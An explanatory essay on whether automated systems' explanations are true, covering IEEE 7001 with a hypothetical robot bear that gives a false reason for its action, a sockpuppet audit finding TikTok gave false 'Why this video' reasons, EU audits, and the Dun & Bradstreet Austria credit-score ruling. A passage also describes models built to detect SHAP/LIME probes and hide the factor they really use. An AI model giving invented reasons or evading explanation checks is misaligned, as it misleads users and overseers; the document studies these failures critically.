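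One hazard in the RoboTED assessment was that a child would believe the bear cared for them. The manual warns parents about this, and the bear says it is a robot when it wakes up. After that it talks to the child through a chatbot, but no entry in the assessment covers what the chatbot says.

### How would an assessor catch a false answer?

RoboTED has no "why did you just do that?" function. Suppose the manufacturer adds one to the next model and has the chatbot answer. One evening the bear crawls up to a floor lamp because its face recognition has mistaken the lampshade for a face. The child asks why, and the bear replies, "I was looking for your ball." The parents put the ball in a cupboard and leave the lamp where it is, and the next evening the bear crawls up to the lamp again.

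Level 3 requires a function that explains the robot's previous action in text or speech. The new bear has one, and the manufacturer can demonstrate it to an assessor in a few seconds.

The bear's reply is false, so it is not transparency under the definition, and a strict assessor could refuse level 3 on that ground. But Winfield and colleagues describe the test for every level as simply determining whether the required property is "demonstrably present". The evidence in their RoboTED example, which is only an outline, consists of documents, a certificate and some features of the bear. The procedure they describe does not include comparing what the system told a user with what caused its behaviour. An assessor would have to suspect the answer before checking it, and a fluent answer gives them little reason to do so.

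Other parts of the standard could reveal the mistake. If RoboTED had a level 4 log for investigators, the log would record the reason for each high-level decision, and a tester could ask "why?" a hundred times and compare the replies with it. RoboTED's log is only level 2 and would contain what the camera saw and how the motors moved, so an engineer would have to run the images through the face recognition again to find the lampshade. Certifiers at the higher levels may get the source code and everything they need to repeat the designers' checks. However, because the five scales are independent, a robot could reach level 3 for users with no log and no certification.

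Comparing answers with a log also works only if the log is accurate. An accurate log is easy to produce for a robot that runs on written rules, as MYCIN did. If a neural network chooses the action, someone must interpret its numbers before a reason can be logged, and that interpretation can be wrong. The working group discussed a version of this problem. Some stakeholders may need an explanation and not just a raw log, but an explanation that the system generates is an interpretation of events and can introduce biases or errors.

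Answers to "What would you do if … ?" are easier to test because they are predictions. Winfield and colleagues imagine someone asking a care robot what it would do if they fell down. If the robot replies that it would call for help, a tester can lie down on the floor and see whether it does. Testers can check many "why" answers in a similar way by changing the supposed cause. If the bear was looking for a ball, it should stay away from the lamp when there is no ball in the room. Researchers used test accounts to check TikTok's "Why this video" explanations in a similar way. None of these checks requires access to the system's internal representation, and the standard could have included them.

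There is also the question of whether people learn anything from a true explanation. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson studied this with a small mobile robot in *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017). Some observers watched only the robot, while others also saw a live display of its plan, which highlighted the parts it was currently carrying out. The researchers then asked what the robot was doing and scored the answers against what it really was doing. Those who had seen the display gave more accurate accounts. (Wortham and Theodorou later helped to write the paper on the draft standard.)

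This scoring measures the accuracy of what a person believes after receiving an explanation, which the levels leave out. But the display took its content directly from the plan the robot was following, so it was faithful by design. The experiment is good evidence that a faithful display can help people who have never seen the robot before, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a false one.

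### Other frameworks on truth

IEEE 7001 is not the only framework for explanations or transparency, and some of the others deal with truth more directly.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), proposes four principles. A system should supply an explanation, its recipients should understand the explanation, the explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its design and when it is confident enough. The report states that the first two principles do not require an explanation to be correct. The third, called explanation accuracy, does. The report distinguishes this from decision accuracy because a system can give the right answer and a false account of how it got there.

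The bear would satisfy the first two principles and fail the third. It might also fail the fourth, since it could have stayed where it was when it was unsure about the lampshade. Phillips and colleagues give the similar example of a bird classifier that should report finding no bird when it is given a picture of an apple.

NIST's principles therefore describe the fault exactly, but an assessor could not use them to detect it. Phillips and colleagues wrote that researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy, and that these measures should be flexible. A tornado warning that omits the meteorology is a good explanation for people who need to take shelter, but it might score badly for accuracy because it contains so little detail. A single accuracy score would be a poor test because it might not distinguish this warning, which is incomplete but contains nothing false, from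 the bear's reply, which is false about the one thing the parents act on.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany, sets out a more detailed procedure. It gives developers and auditors a catalogue with six dimensions, one of which is transparency. Within transparency, the catalogue treats users and affected people separately from experts, and has further headings for whether the system can be audited and for keeping control as things change. The assessment under each heading starts with the risks, followed by objectives, criteria for meeting them, the measures taken and an overall judgement.

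This order gives an auditor a better opportunity to detect the bear's false explanations than a list of features does. If the assessment names "parents act on a false explanation" as a risk, the next step is to set a criterion for it, such as the share of answers that match the log. If the assessment never names that risk, the file can be thorough without showing that the bear makes up its reasons.

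The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have since published two joint texts. The first, TS 6254, is a technical specification on explainability issued in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It describes methods and gives guidance on choosing among them. It distinguishes a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, from a "justification", which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whatever affected it. (This is not quite the sense of justification used for MYCIN.) Either one counts as an explanation when put into words that people can understand.

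A lender's statement that three missed payments were enough to refuse a loan can be an explanation under TS 6254 even if the model refused it because of the applicant's postcode. The applicant will probably take the missed payments for the actual cause. The specification also allows explanations for end users to put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is sensible in principle, since people can do more with the factors they control, but here it gives the applicant neither comprehension nor control, because clearing the missed payments and reapplying from the same address leaves the postcode unchanged.

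TS 6254 does have a term for a useful test, "behavioural accuracy", which is how closely the outcomes an explanation leads to match the decisions the system actually makes. The spam filter's explanation about the unknown address would do badly on this test. However, a false explanation can do well if it happens to predict the system's decisions. For example, if nearly everyone in that postcode had also missed three payments, the lender's explanation would match most of the model's decisions.

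ISO/IEC 12792, the second text, is a full international standard from November 2025. It classifies the information that an organisation might disclose about an AI system, from its effects on workers and the environment to its recommended uses, models and datasets. CEN/CLC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) is the European edition and has the same text. The European standards bodies gave their member countries until May 2026 to adopt it as a national standard. The standard is meant to give everyone the same vocabulary, and organisations can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each item before deciding what to disclose. It has no procedure for checking what a company discloses, and filling in every heading would not prevent a company from selling the bear.

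### What designers made of the levels

In late 2021, shortly before IEEE published the standard, Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 designers about IEEE 7001's user levels and then interviewed 22 of them. The standard's definition of designers also includes developers, managers and others who build or run the systems it covers. Of the 36 who answered, 30 agreed that transparency for users was important, and 23 of 36 found it difficult to design.

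In the interviews, each designer considered one of the first three levels in one of two scenarios from the standard's appendices, either a video site that moderates uploads or a company that scores loan applicants. The standard recommends levels 1 to 3 for both. Only four of the 22 designers thought the level they saw was appropriate, while 11 thought it could be under certain conditions and seven did not think it was appropriate.

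Some of their objections concern what explanations are for. A product manager in finance said that an applicant who had been refused a loan needed to know what to do next, and that an explanation without this would only frustrate people. A customer who had been refused a phone contract later made a similar complaint in court, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Another designer thought that telling video makers why the site had rejected their work came too late, because they could have made a different video if they had known what the site was looking for.

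A software engineer with 30 years' experience criticised the yes-or-no test. Asked about level 1, he said he could not tell whether he had provided "accessible information", because the level does not specify who the users are or what they need to know. He also suggested imagining a malicious engineer who follows the specification exactly. If the system had three or four reasons for refusing a loan, that engineer could pick the one that would cause the most offence. Every reason in his example is true, so a check for honesty would not detect this choice.

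The designers also disagreed with the standard's view that each level is typically more challenging than the one before. Half of those who rated level 2, the interactive training material, called it difficult, compared with roughly a third for level 3 and somewhat more than a third for level 4. Only level 5 seemed harder than level 2. Perhaps the designers were thinking of the work involved in producing good training material, and assumed that a brief explanation of a recent action would be simple to generate, as it is when nobody checks whether the explanation is true.

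Schor and colleagues asked the designers they surveyed what good transparency would consist of, and list ten principles that came up at least twice. For example, the information should be clear, complete, simple, well timed and compliant with data protection law, and it should give users confidence and trust. None of the ten requires the information to be true of the system. The designers may have thought this too obvious to mention, but a team that worked from this list could produce the bear's reply about the ball and be satisfied with it.

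The study is small, and the researchers recruited partly through LinkedIn and former colleagues. Most interviewees worked in France, and many worked for small companies. The study measured designers' opinions of the levels and did not test whether the levels help users. Its most practical finding may be that 18 of the 22 interviewees did not use standards when designing the parts of a system that users see, and that ten did not seem to know what an official standard was.

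### The case for a generic standard

Winfield and colleagues anticipated several of these complaints. They write that it was sometimes hard to foresee what people would want transparency for, and that without knowing the purpose they could not easily determine what to require or how to measure it. Functional integrity faces the same difficulty, and a standard for every autonomous system cannot avoid it. They add that people disagree about whether a system is transparent if someone can inspect every part of it and still not understand its behavior, as may happen with a neural network. They also cite a study in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model. Transparency can also conflict with security and privacy. For instance, RoboTED's explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

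The standard has two acknowledged limitations. It gives no detailed advice on how to build the features it calls for, and some of its higher levels depend on techniques that were not ready in 2021, including the "why" and "what if" functions and ways of verifying systems that learn.

They argue that an assessment is worth having even when the result is poor. If a company has to report level 0 for investigators, buyers learn something they would otherwise have found out only after an accident. This is a fair point about most of the scales. It is weaker for levels 3 and 4 of the users' scale, where a false explanation can raise the score, so a bear that invents reasons for its behaviour gets a higher level than one that gives none.

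The standard's broad scope is the other part of the defence. Winfield and colleagues call the draft an "umbrella" standard, because its requirements had to apply to every autonomous system, yet be precise enough for an assessor to determine whether a feature is present. More specific standards, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, would adapt them to fields such as healthcare or autonomous vehicles. A standard for credit scoring could require a lender to take a few hundred refused applications, change the factor that each refusal letter cites, and count how often the decision changes. IEEE's page for the standard lists no current projects for the working group that wrote it.

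But the working group could have required evidence that a sample of the system's answers matched its behaviour, and let each manufacturer decide how to collect it. An assessor could still answer yes or no, for a teddy bear as well as for a loan model, so the standard's generality doesn't really explain why the levels lack a check for truth. The requirement would make level 3 more expensive to reach, and in 2021, when few robots could explain their behaviour at all, that may have seemed too much to ask.

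## TikTok's "Why this video" explanations, audited with test accounts

TikTok gave its users a "why" function in December 2022. The app's main screen, the For You feed, shows an endless series of short videos that a recommender system selects for each user. According to TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022), users could open a video's share menu and tap "Why this video" to see reasons for the recommendation. These were of four kinds: the user's own activity (such as watching, liking, sharing, commenting or searching), accounts that the user followed or that TikTok suggested, recent posts from the user's region, and videos that were popular there. The button would have satisfied an assessor who checks only whether a "why" function exists, as under IEEE 7001.

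Someone who watched a few videos about heartbreak after a breakup and now sees little else might tap "Why this video" to find out what to do differently. A reason has functional integrity for them if it names something they did that caused TikTok to show them the videos, so that doing less of it would lead to fewer.

A journalist for dot.LA tried the feature and mostly got two reasons, that they had shared related content and that they enjoyed long videos. One recommended video was a review of the film *Babylon*. It was probably recommended because the journalist had sent another review of the film to the person they saw it with, but the journalist had to work that out.

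### The audit

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested TikTok's explanations with sockpuppets, automated accounts that pose as ordinary users. Outsiders cannot see how TikTok ranks videos, but they can control what these accounts do.

1. The researchers gave the accounts different behaviour. Some did not engage with the videos, while others liked them, shared them or followed their creators.
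2. The accounts went through the For You feed. The researchers saved the videos, the data attached to them (such as hashtags), and TikTok's explanation whenever there was one.
3. They compared the explanations with the data about the videos and with what each account had done. Many of TikTok's reasons refer to "similar" videos, which is a vague word, so one of their measures counted two videos as similar if they shared at least one hashtag.
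4. From these comparisons they judged the explanations' accuracy, meaning whether the stated reasons fitted the facts, and their comprehensiveness, meaning how fully they accounted for the recommendation.

One test account had never commented on anything, yet the explanation for 34% of the videos TikTok recommended to it was "You commented on similar videos". The researchers also found many other explanations that did not fit the accounts' behaviour, though the 34% figure is not an error rate for the whole feature.

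The explanations also always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". This may well be true, and popularity may have affected the ranking, but a reason given for every video cannot explain why a user was shown this one rather than another popular video.

### What a test account can and cannot prove

"You commented on similar videos" is a statement about the user's past and, as an answer to "Why this video?", also implies that those comments contributed to the recommendation. The test account had made no comments, so both claims are false, however "similar" is defined. The researchers could establish this without seeing TikTok's code.

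An explanation can match a test account's behaviour and still be wrong about why a video was recommended. For example, an account that has liked ten baking videos might receive an eleventh with the reason "You liked similar videos". If the account also watched the ten videos to the end, the recommender may have responded only to that. The account did like similar videos, so the auditor cannot reject the explanation, whether or not the likes had any effect.

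The number of incompatible explanations is therefore a minimum for the number of wrong ones. If TikTok's software gave commenting as a reason for a third of all videos regardless of who was watching, most people who sometimes comment would never notice the error. It would be visible only on an account that had never commented.

Cloned accounts could better test whether a stated reason caused a recommendation. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's mobile app, compared the app's feed controls using test accounts cloned to start from the same history. An auditor of explanations could make 20 clones and have only ten of them comment on baking videos. If both groups then saw "You commented on similar videos" equally often, the explanation would not indicate whether an account had commented. If only the commenting group received more baking videos, commenting would be a cause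 of the recommendations.

Gummadi had already taken part in an audit that could test for omissions. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) studied the "Why am I seeing this?" explanations that Facebook attached to advertisements. The researchers bought advertisements and compared the characteristics they had targeted with the explanations that volunteers received. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. When an advertisement targeted several characteristics, Facebook seemed to mention only the most common one. An advertiser could therefore have hidden that it was targeting people interested in a particular illness by also targeting smartphone owners. Like the spam filter's reply about *free*, the explanation would have been true but left out the characteristic that mattered.

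TikTok has no equivalent of the advertiser's order form for ordinary recommendations. An auditor knows what the account did, but not what the recommender was looking for. (Even on Facebook, the company's own software decided which of the eligible people saw an advertisement, so the order form was only part of the cause.)

### Innocent readings of the 34%

TikTok hedged its explanations by stating in the prompt that the reasons for a recommendation "may include" those listed, as Social Media Today noted when the feature appeared. The hedge is fair about causes, because it commits TikTok only to the possibility that a comment played a part, but it doesn't help when the user made no comment. TikTok offered the list as reasons for recommending a particular video, and "You commented" describes a particular user, so it is hard to read the list as things that affect recommendations in general.

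The phrase "You commented on similar videos" might also be a poor description of a real part of the calculation. Recommender systems commonly predict whether a user will comment on a video, and TikTok's software might show this reason when the predicted chance is high. Auditors could look for signs of this by checking whether the reason appears mainly on videos that attract many comments. This is perhaps the most plausible of the innocent readings, but the explanation would still mislead the person with the heartbreak videos, who never commented on similar videos.

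Another possibility is that TikTok treats suspected bots differently. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this risk for its own test accounts, which connected through a service that disguised their location. TikTok made a related objection when the *Wall Street Journal* used test accounts to show how the feed could lead people to harmful material, saying the experiment "isn't representative of real user behavior", according to Popular Science's *TikTok to tell users the ‘why’ behind ‘For You’*.

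That objection weakens the 34% figure somewhat. Real people who never comment may see the false reason at a different rate, and researchers could find out by asking them to share their explanations. The finding that the reason was false still stands, because a statement about an account's history can be wrong even if the account doesn't behave like a typical person.

### What changed by 2025

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried in January and February 2025 to repeat earlier audits of the For You feed. They mainly followed two studies of what personalises the feed. They took only some of the measures from Mousavi and colleagues, so they did not retest the explanations.

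The work took roughly nine person-months. The code for one earlier study was no longer available, and the code for the other lacked essential parts. TikTok changed its web pages several times while the researchers were collecting data. It banned five of their accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit.

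In the earlier studies, following a creator had the strongest effect on the feed, but in 2025 watching videos did. Accounts that played videos on their chosen topics four times received noticeably more videos on those topics, while playing them twice made little difference compared with once. The evidence that watching now has a stronger effect than following is fairly thin, because most of the set-ups ran only once and the conclusions depended on how the researchers measured similarity. TikTok's recommender may have changed, but some of the difference may come from flaws in the earlier methods. In one earlier design, the accounts watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others.

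If watching matters most, a person who lingers over heartbreak videos will keep getting them even if they never like or post anything. An explanation that mentions comments would lead them to change the wrong habit.

Mosnar and colleagues also used the right of access in European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their test accounts. The viewing histories matched the accounts' activity almost exactly, but most of the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app did appear. The recommender may therefore not have used the test accounts' likes. If so, the explanation "You liked similar videos" would have matched an account's behaviour even though its likes could not have influenced the recommendation.

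These records are also evidence against another innocent explanation for the 34%, that TikTok logged comments by mistake. The records Mosnar and colleagues received left out things the accounts had done, but this explanation would require TikTok to have recorded comments the accounts never made.

Comparisons between cloned accounts would be very noisy. When Mosnar and colleagues ran two accounts with identical behaviour, the hashtags in their feeds overlapped by only 10% on average, compared with 35% in a 2022 study. The feeds of a single pair would soon diverge whether or not one account commented, so an auditor would need many pairs to detect an effect of commenting.

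Findings like these can go out of date, which matters more for some claims than for others. Watching may no longer be the strongest influence, and a third of explanations may no longer be wrong in the same way. But a single account without comments was enough to show that TikTok was giving a false reason at the time, and this remains true even if the app has since changed.

### Article 27 and the official audits

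Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires a platform that uses a recommender system to set out the system's "main parameters" in its terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options users have for changing them. The platform must explain why it suggests certain information, giving at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. According to Recital 70, the purpose is for users to understand how the platform prioritises information for them.

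A platform can do all this in a general description. The article does not clearly require a reason for each video, so a false reason behind the "Why this video" button does not obviously breach it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* reports that TikTok took "main parameters" to mean "broad categories of signals" and named three: information about the user, the content and interactions. A description this broad is hard to get wrong, but the person with the heartbreak videos would learn from it only that their behaviour matters somehow.

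The Act also requires the largest platforms to commission an independent audit every year. TikTok hired the accounting firm KPMG for the first one. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that KPMG checked the most significant criteria by having TikTok walk it through the process and then inspecting the documentation. This can establish that TikTok has a documented list of criteria, but not that its recommender follows the list.

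YouTube's auditor, EY, went further by inspecting the recommender's documentation and code, and determined that the main parameters matched what YouTube tells the public. This at least checks whether YouTube's description is true, although Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, regards it as mostly a formality. He points out that both auditors declined to give an opinion on how the algorithms were designed or how they operated.

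KPMG was more open about its limits, reporting that it lacked the evidence to determine whether TikTok's options had properly altered the recommendations throughout the audit period. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms with comparable problems received positive ones. They want official auditors to simulate users, as Mousavi and colleagues did. They think the 34% result shows the danger of a circular check, in which an auditor relies on information from the system it is auditing.

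The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, has pursued TikTok on other grounds. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) lists three sets of preliminary findings from 2026, on addictive design in February, the protection of minors in July, and "rabbit holes" in November. The November findings concern people much like the one with the heartbreak videos. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

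The November finding is based on Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce risks. It does not address whether TikTok gives users true reasons for its recommendations. The finding is not final, and TikTok can still contest it.

Solarova and colleagues report that the explanation features had disappeared from TikTok by the time they wrote their paper. If Article 27 requires only general parameters, TikTok could remove the features without breaching it. Removing them may even be safer for TikTok, because a test account could contradict a specific explanation such as "You commented on similar videos", while it is hard to imagine how one could contradict "broad categories of signals".

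## Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the customer refused a phone contract

TikTok could drop its explanations because the law probably did not require one for each video. A credit-scoring company has less freedom, because Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets a person subject to an automated decision demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian woman spent years trying to find out what this entitled her to.

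*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a customer identified only as CK. A mobile phone operator refused to give her, or extend, a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, rated her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect and did not have to tell her more than it already had.

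Dun & Bradstreet Austria had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the agency added nothing to its explanation. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the agency had already complied.

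In its vague explanation, the agency told CK that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had turned her down as a bad risk. Vienna's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), heard her appeal against the city's refusal and concluded that the agency's information was very probably false.

A more innocent explanation is that the agency may have calculated more than one score. A German judgment, LG Bayreuth (2025), describes a credit agency that calculates a basic score for each person and then adjusts it for the industry of the business requesting it and the type of transaction. If the Austrian agency did something similar, it may have sent CK a genuine score that was not the one the operator received. Even an accurate account of that score would hardly have helped her contest the refusal, because the operator had received the result of a different calculation.

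### What the expert wanted the agency to disclose

The Vienna court had to specify exactly what the agency must do, so it appointed a university professor as an expert. He drew up a minimum list:

1. the personal data that the agency used as factors, such as date of birth, address and sex
2. a mathematical formula that produces CK's score when someone enters her values
3. the value the agency gave her for each factor
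4. the ranges within which different data get the same value, so that she could see, for instance, at what age her value would have changed

An agency could supply all this and still have used a different formula, so the expert added a test. The agency would list at least 100 people it had scored by the same method, starting with the six months before and after CK's score, and state when and for whom it had produced each result. It would document the calculation for all of them, or for at least 25 the court picked, and explain every score that the formula did not predict. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the agency's computer systems.

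Neither IEEE 7001 nor KPMG's audit of TikTok included anything this demanding. Sample size matters, though. If the agency had an undisclosed rule that changed the scores of 5% of people, a random sample of 25 would include nobody affected 28% of the time. With a sample of 100, that would happen less than 1% of the time.

The Vienna court was prepared to order these disclosures, but first it asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled CK to them. It worried that if people had no way to check an explanation, any company could give a false one and the right would be worthless.

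### The judgment of 27 February 2025

In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Its main purpose is to let people use their other GDPR rights, which are to express their point of view on an automated decision and to contest it. Unlike the definition in IEEE 7001, the legal test therefore includes what the person will do with the explanation.

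The Court held that a company cannot comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The company also cannot refuse on the grounds that the process is too complicated to explain. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The agency's statement about "equal weighting" is concise, but CK could not have used it to argue that the operator should have accepted her. It has the same fault as the spam filter's message that the weighted sum exceeded the threshold, and it may also have been untrue.

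As a middle way, the Court suggested that it might be enough to give CK a counterfactual explanation, telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is slightly at odds with the requirement that she understand which data the agency used, since a counterfactual can be true and still leave out most of that data.

The Court also dealt with the mismatch between the two results. If the agency had never shown CK the profile it made for the operator, she had a right to see it. If the results really differed, the agency had to explain how it had obtained the result the operator used and why that result differed from the one it had disclosed.

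The judgment is less satisfying on how to check whether an explanation is true. The Court did not adopt the expert's list or give CK the means to verify the explanation herself. It treated her right to check her personal data as a separate matter, but she could confirm that the data are correct and still not know how the agency combined them.

The rules on trade secrets may partly fill this gap. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision had, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR. So the company no longer makes the final decision on what is secret, and somebody outside it sees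 the formula. That person could run the expert's comparison on the agency's past scores, but the judgment does not require it, and an official who only has to decide whether the formula is secret might never check that it is the right one.

### A score with three inputs

An invented case shows what each kind of explanation would give someone in CK's position. Suppose an agency gives every applicant marks from 0 to 10 for age, address and payment record, and calculates

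score = 0.6 × age + 0.2 × address + 0.2 × payments

A phone operator accepts everyone who scores 6 or more. One applicant is 27 and gets 4 for her age. She gets 10 for her address, which is in a prosperous district, and 6 for payments, because she has an unpaid bill. Her score is 2.4 + 2.0 + 1.2 = 5.6, and the operator refuses her.

The agency tells her that it considered her age, address and payment record and weighted them equally. The list of factors is correct, but with equal weights her score would be (4 + 10 + 6) / 3, or about 6.7, and she would have the contract. Anyone who does the sum can see that the explanation doesn't reproduce the result.

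A false explanation can also reproduce the correct result. If the agency claimed that payments made up 80% of the score, age 20% and address nothing, the sum would be 4.8 + 0.8 = 5.6, which is the applicant's actual score. She could not discover from that score alone that her age had counted for three times as much as the agency admitted. Comparison with other people's scores would soon expose the error. For someone with 4 for age, 0 for address and 10 for payments, the claimed formula gives 8.8, but the real one gives 4.4. This is why the expert in Vienna wanted at least 100 other cases.

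**Counterfactuals.** The usual way to find a counterfactual explanation is to look for the smallest change that would have altered the decision:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 6

Here x stands for the applicant's real marks, x′ for an altered set, f for the score, and d for the distance between the two sets. The simplest distance is the total number of marks that change.

The smallest sufficient change is one more mark for age, which brings the score to 6.2. One more mark for payments would bring it only to 5.8, and her address already has full marks. If the agency gives a 5 for age to people who are 30 or older, the explanation would be "If you had been 30, the operator would have accepted you." This is true, but she can only wait three years.

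To get something she can act on, somebody has to add the condition that her age stays the same. The smallest change is then two more marks for payments, which makes exactly 6.0. If paying the bill would earn her those two marks, the explanation becomes "If you had paid your outstanding bill, the operator would have accepted you." This is also true, and she can pay the bill and apply again. (It's not a promise, because the agency could change its weights in the meantime.)

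The advice about the bill helps her get a phone contract but would not help her contest the decision. If she thinks it unfair to count youth so heavily, she needs the counterfactual about her age, even though she cannot change her age. A company that can choose between these two true explanations will probably give the one about the bill.

**SHAP and LIME.** For a weighted sum like this one, and with the average applicant as the starting point, the share of the score that SHAP assigns to each input has a simple formula:

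contribution = weight × (applicant's mark − average mark)

The result depends on which group's average the agency uses. The table compares her first with all applicants, whose average score is 7.0, and then with applicants who only just passed, whose average is 6.0.

| | Age | Address | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her mark | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Average mark, all applicants | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Contribution | −1.8 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
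| Average mark, those who just passed | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Contribution | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.6 |

The first set of contributions adds up to −1.4, the gap between 5.6 and 7.0, and age accounts for most of the reduction. The second set adds up to −0.4, and the largest negative contribution comes from the unpaid bill. Both calculations are correct, so an agency that wanted to draw attention away from age could pick the second without lying. The applicant can't learn from either version how much would have to change for her to pass.

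LIME, another widely used method, creates many variations of the applicant's data and obtains the model's score for each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the variations most similar to the applicant's data most heavily. For this score, LIME would recover roughly the real weights. A formula with three terms can be understood without it, though, and companies use LIME, like SHAP, mostly for models that are too complicated to read.

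Both methods can also give misleading explanations of those models, because they commonly work by feeding the model artificial data, much of which looks unlike any real person's. Researchers have shown that someone can build a model that recognises such data and behaves harmlessly on it, but decides real cases by a factor that its owner wants to hide. The explanation then lists innocent factors. A check against past decisions about real people is harder to defeat this way, because the hidden factor operates in those cases.

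### What courts did with the test

After the judgment, the case returned to Vienna, where the administrative court still had to decide what the agency must disclose. No such decision seems to have become public, so it is unclear whether CK ever found out why the operator refused her.

In a circular of 11 March 2025, less than two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) told the industry association for financial services what the Court now required. That September, the privacy group noyb (2025) published a decision in which the authority applied similar principles to a company's refusal to give a customer an energy contract because of an automated score. The authority found that the firm behind the score had given the customer no meaningful information about the logic involved.

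Some German courts have also asked for detailed explanations. In April 2025, the Bayreuth regional court required a credit agency to explain which data counted, how, and with what weight. German courts had treated such weights as trade secrets since a ruling in 2014, but the Bayreuth court did not accept this as a reason to withhold them.

In November 2025, the administrative court in Wiesbaden considered the case of a person whose loan application had failed after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gave them a score of 85.96%. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court found SCHUFA had not explained the factors and weights behind the score. The score could easily mislead someone because it looks like a good exam mark. The Bayreuth judgment describes this kind of score as the share of people in a group who meet their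 payment obligations, so 85.96% would mean that about 14 in every 100 do not, which a lender may consider a poor risk.

Much of the later litigation concerns who has the right to an explanation, which depends on whether there was an automated decision. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, in 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if another company's action depends heavily on the result. Courts disagree about how to prove that dependence. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that the regional court in Bamberg inferred it from the way businesses use the score and from several bank letters. The city's higher regional court, OLG Bamberg, took a narrower view in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), holding that producing a score or passing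 it on is not enough.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) was similarly strict in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and two years later he asked the credit agency for information about it. A lower court sided with him because a bad score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment in instalments or by invoice. The agency objected that the lower court should not rule against it merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision. The Supreme Administrative Court agreed and overturned the ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about this man.

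Germany's Federal Court of Justice followed on 21 October 2026 with a ruling on four people who wanted to know how SCHUFA's scoring method worked. SCHUFA had already sent them tables that included their scores, the probability that they would pay, and the types of data it had used, with the default risk for each (Schebitz, 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*). *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that their right to an explanation of the method depends on whether the score largely determined a company's decision about a contract. The court sent all four cases back, and judges in Dresden must hear them again (n-tv, 2026, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*).

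Commentators don't quite agree on who gained from this. Schebitz sees more clarity but also higher hurdles for consumers. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, notes that SCHUFA need not disclose anything further for now, but that the court strengthened consumers' position on proof. This could matter a great deal, because usually only the lender knows how it used the score.

CK would probably pass these stricter tests, since the operator cited her credit assessment when it refused her, but people who want to understand their score before applying for a mortgage probably would not. The restriction follows from the purpose the Court of Justice gave the right, because without a decision there is nothing to contest. But an explanation would be just as useful to someone who hopes to improve their score before applying, and there are many such people. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by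 the German consumer federation vzbv, cites SCHUFA's own figure of about 68 million people on its files and discusses complaints that SCHUFA's new score is hard to understand.

### Article 86 and the American duty to give reasons

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems for assessing creditworthiness, to make a decision that significantly affects someone. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

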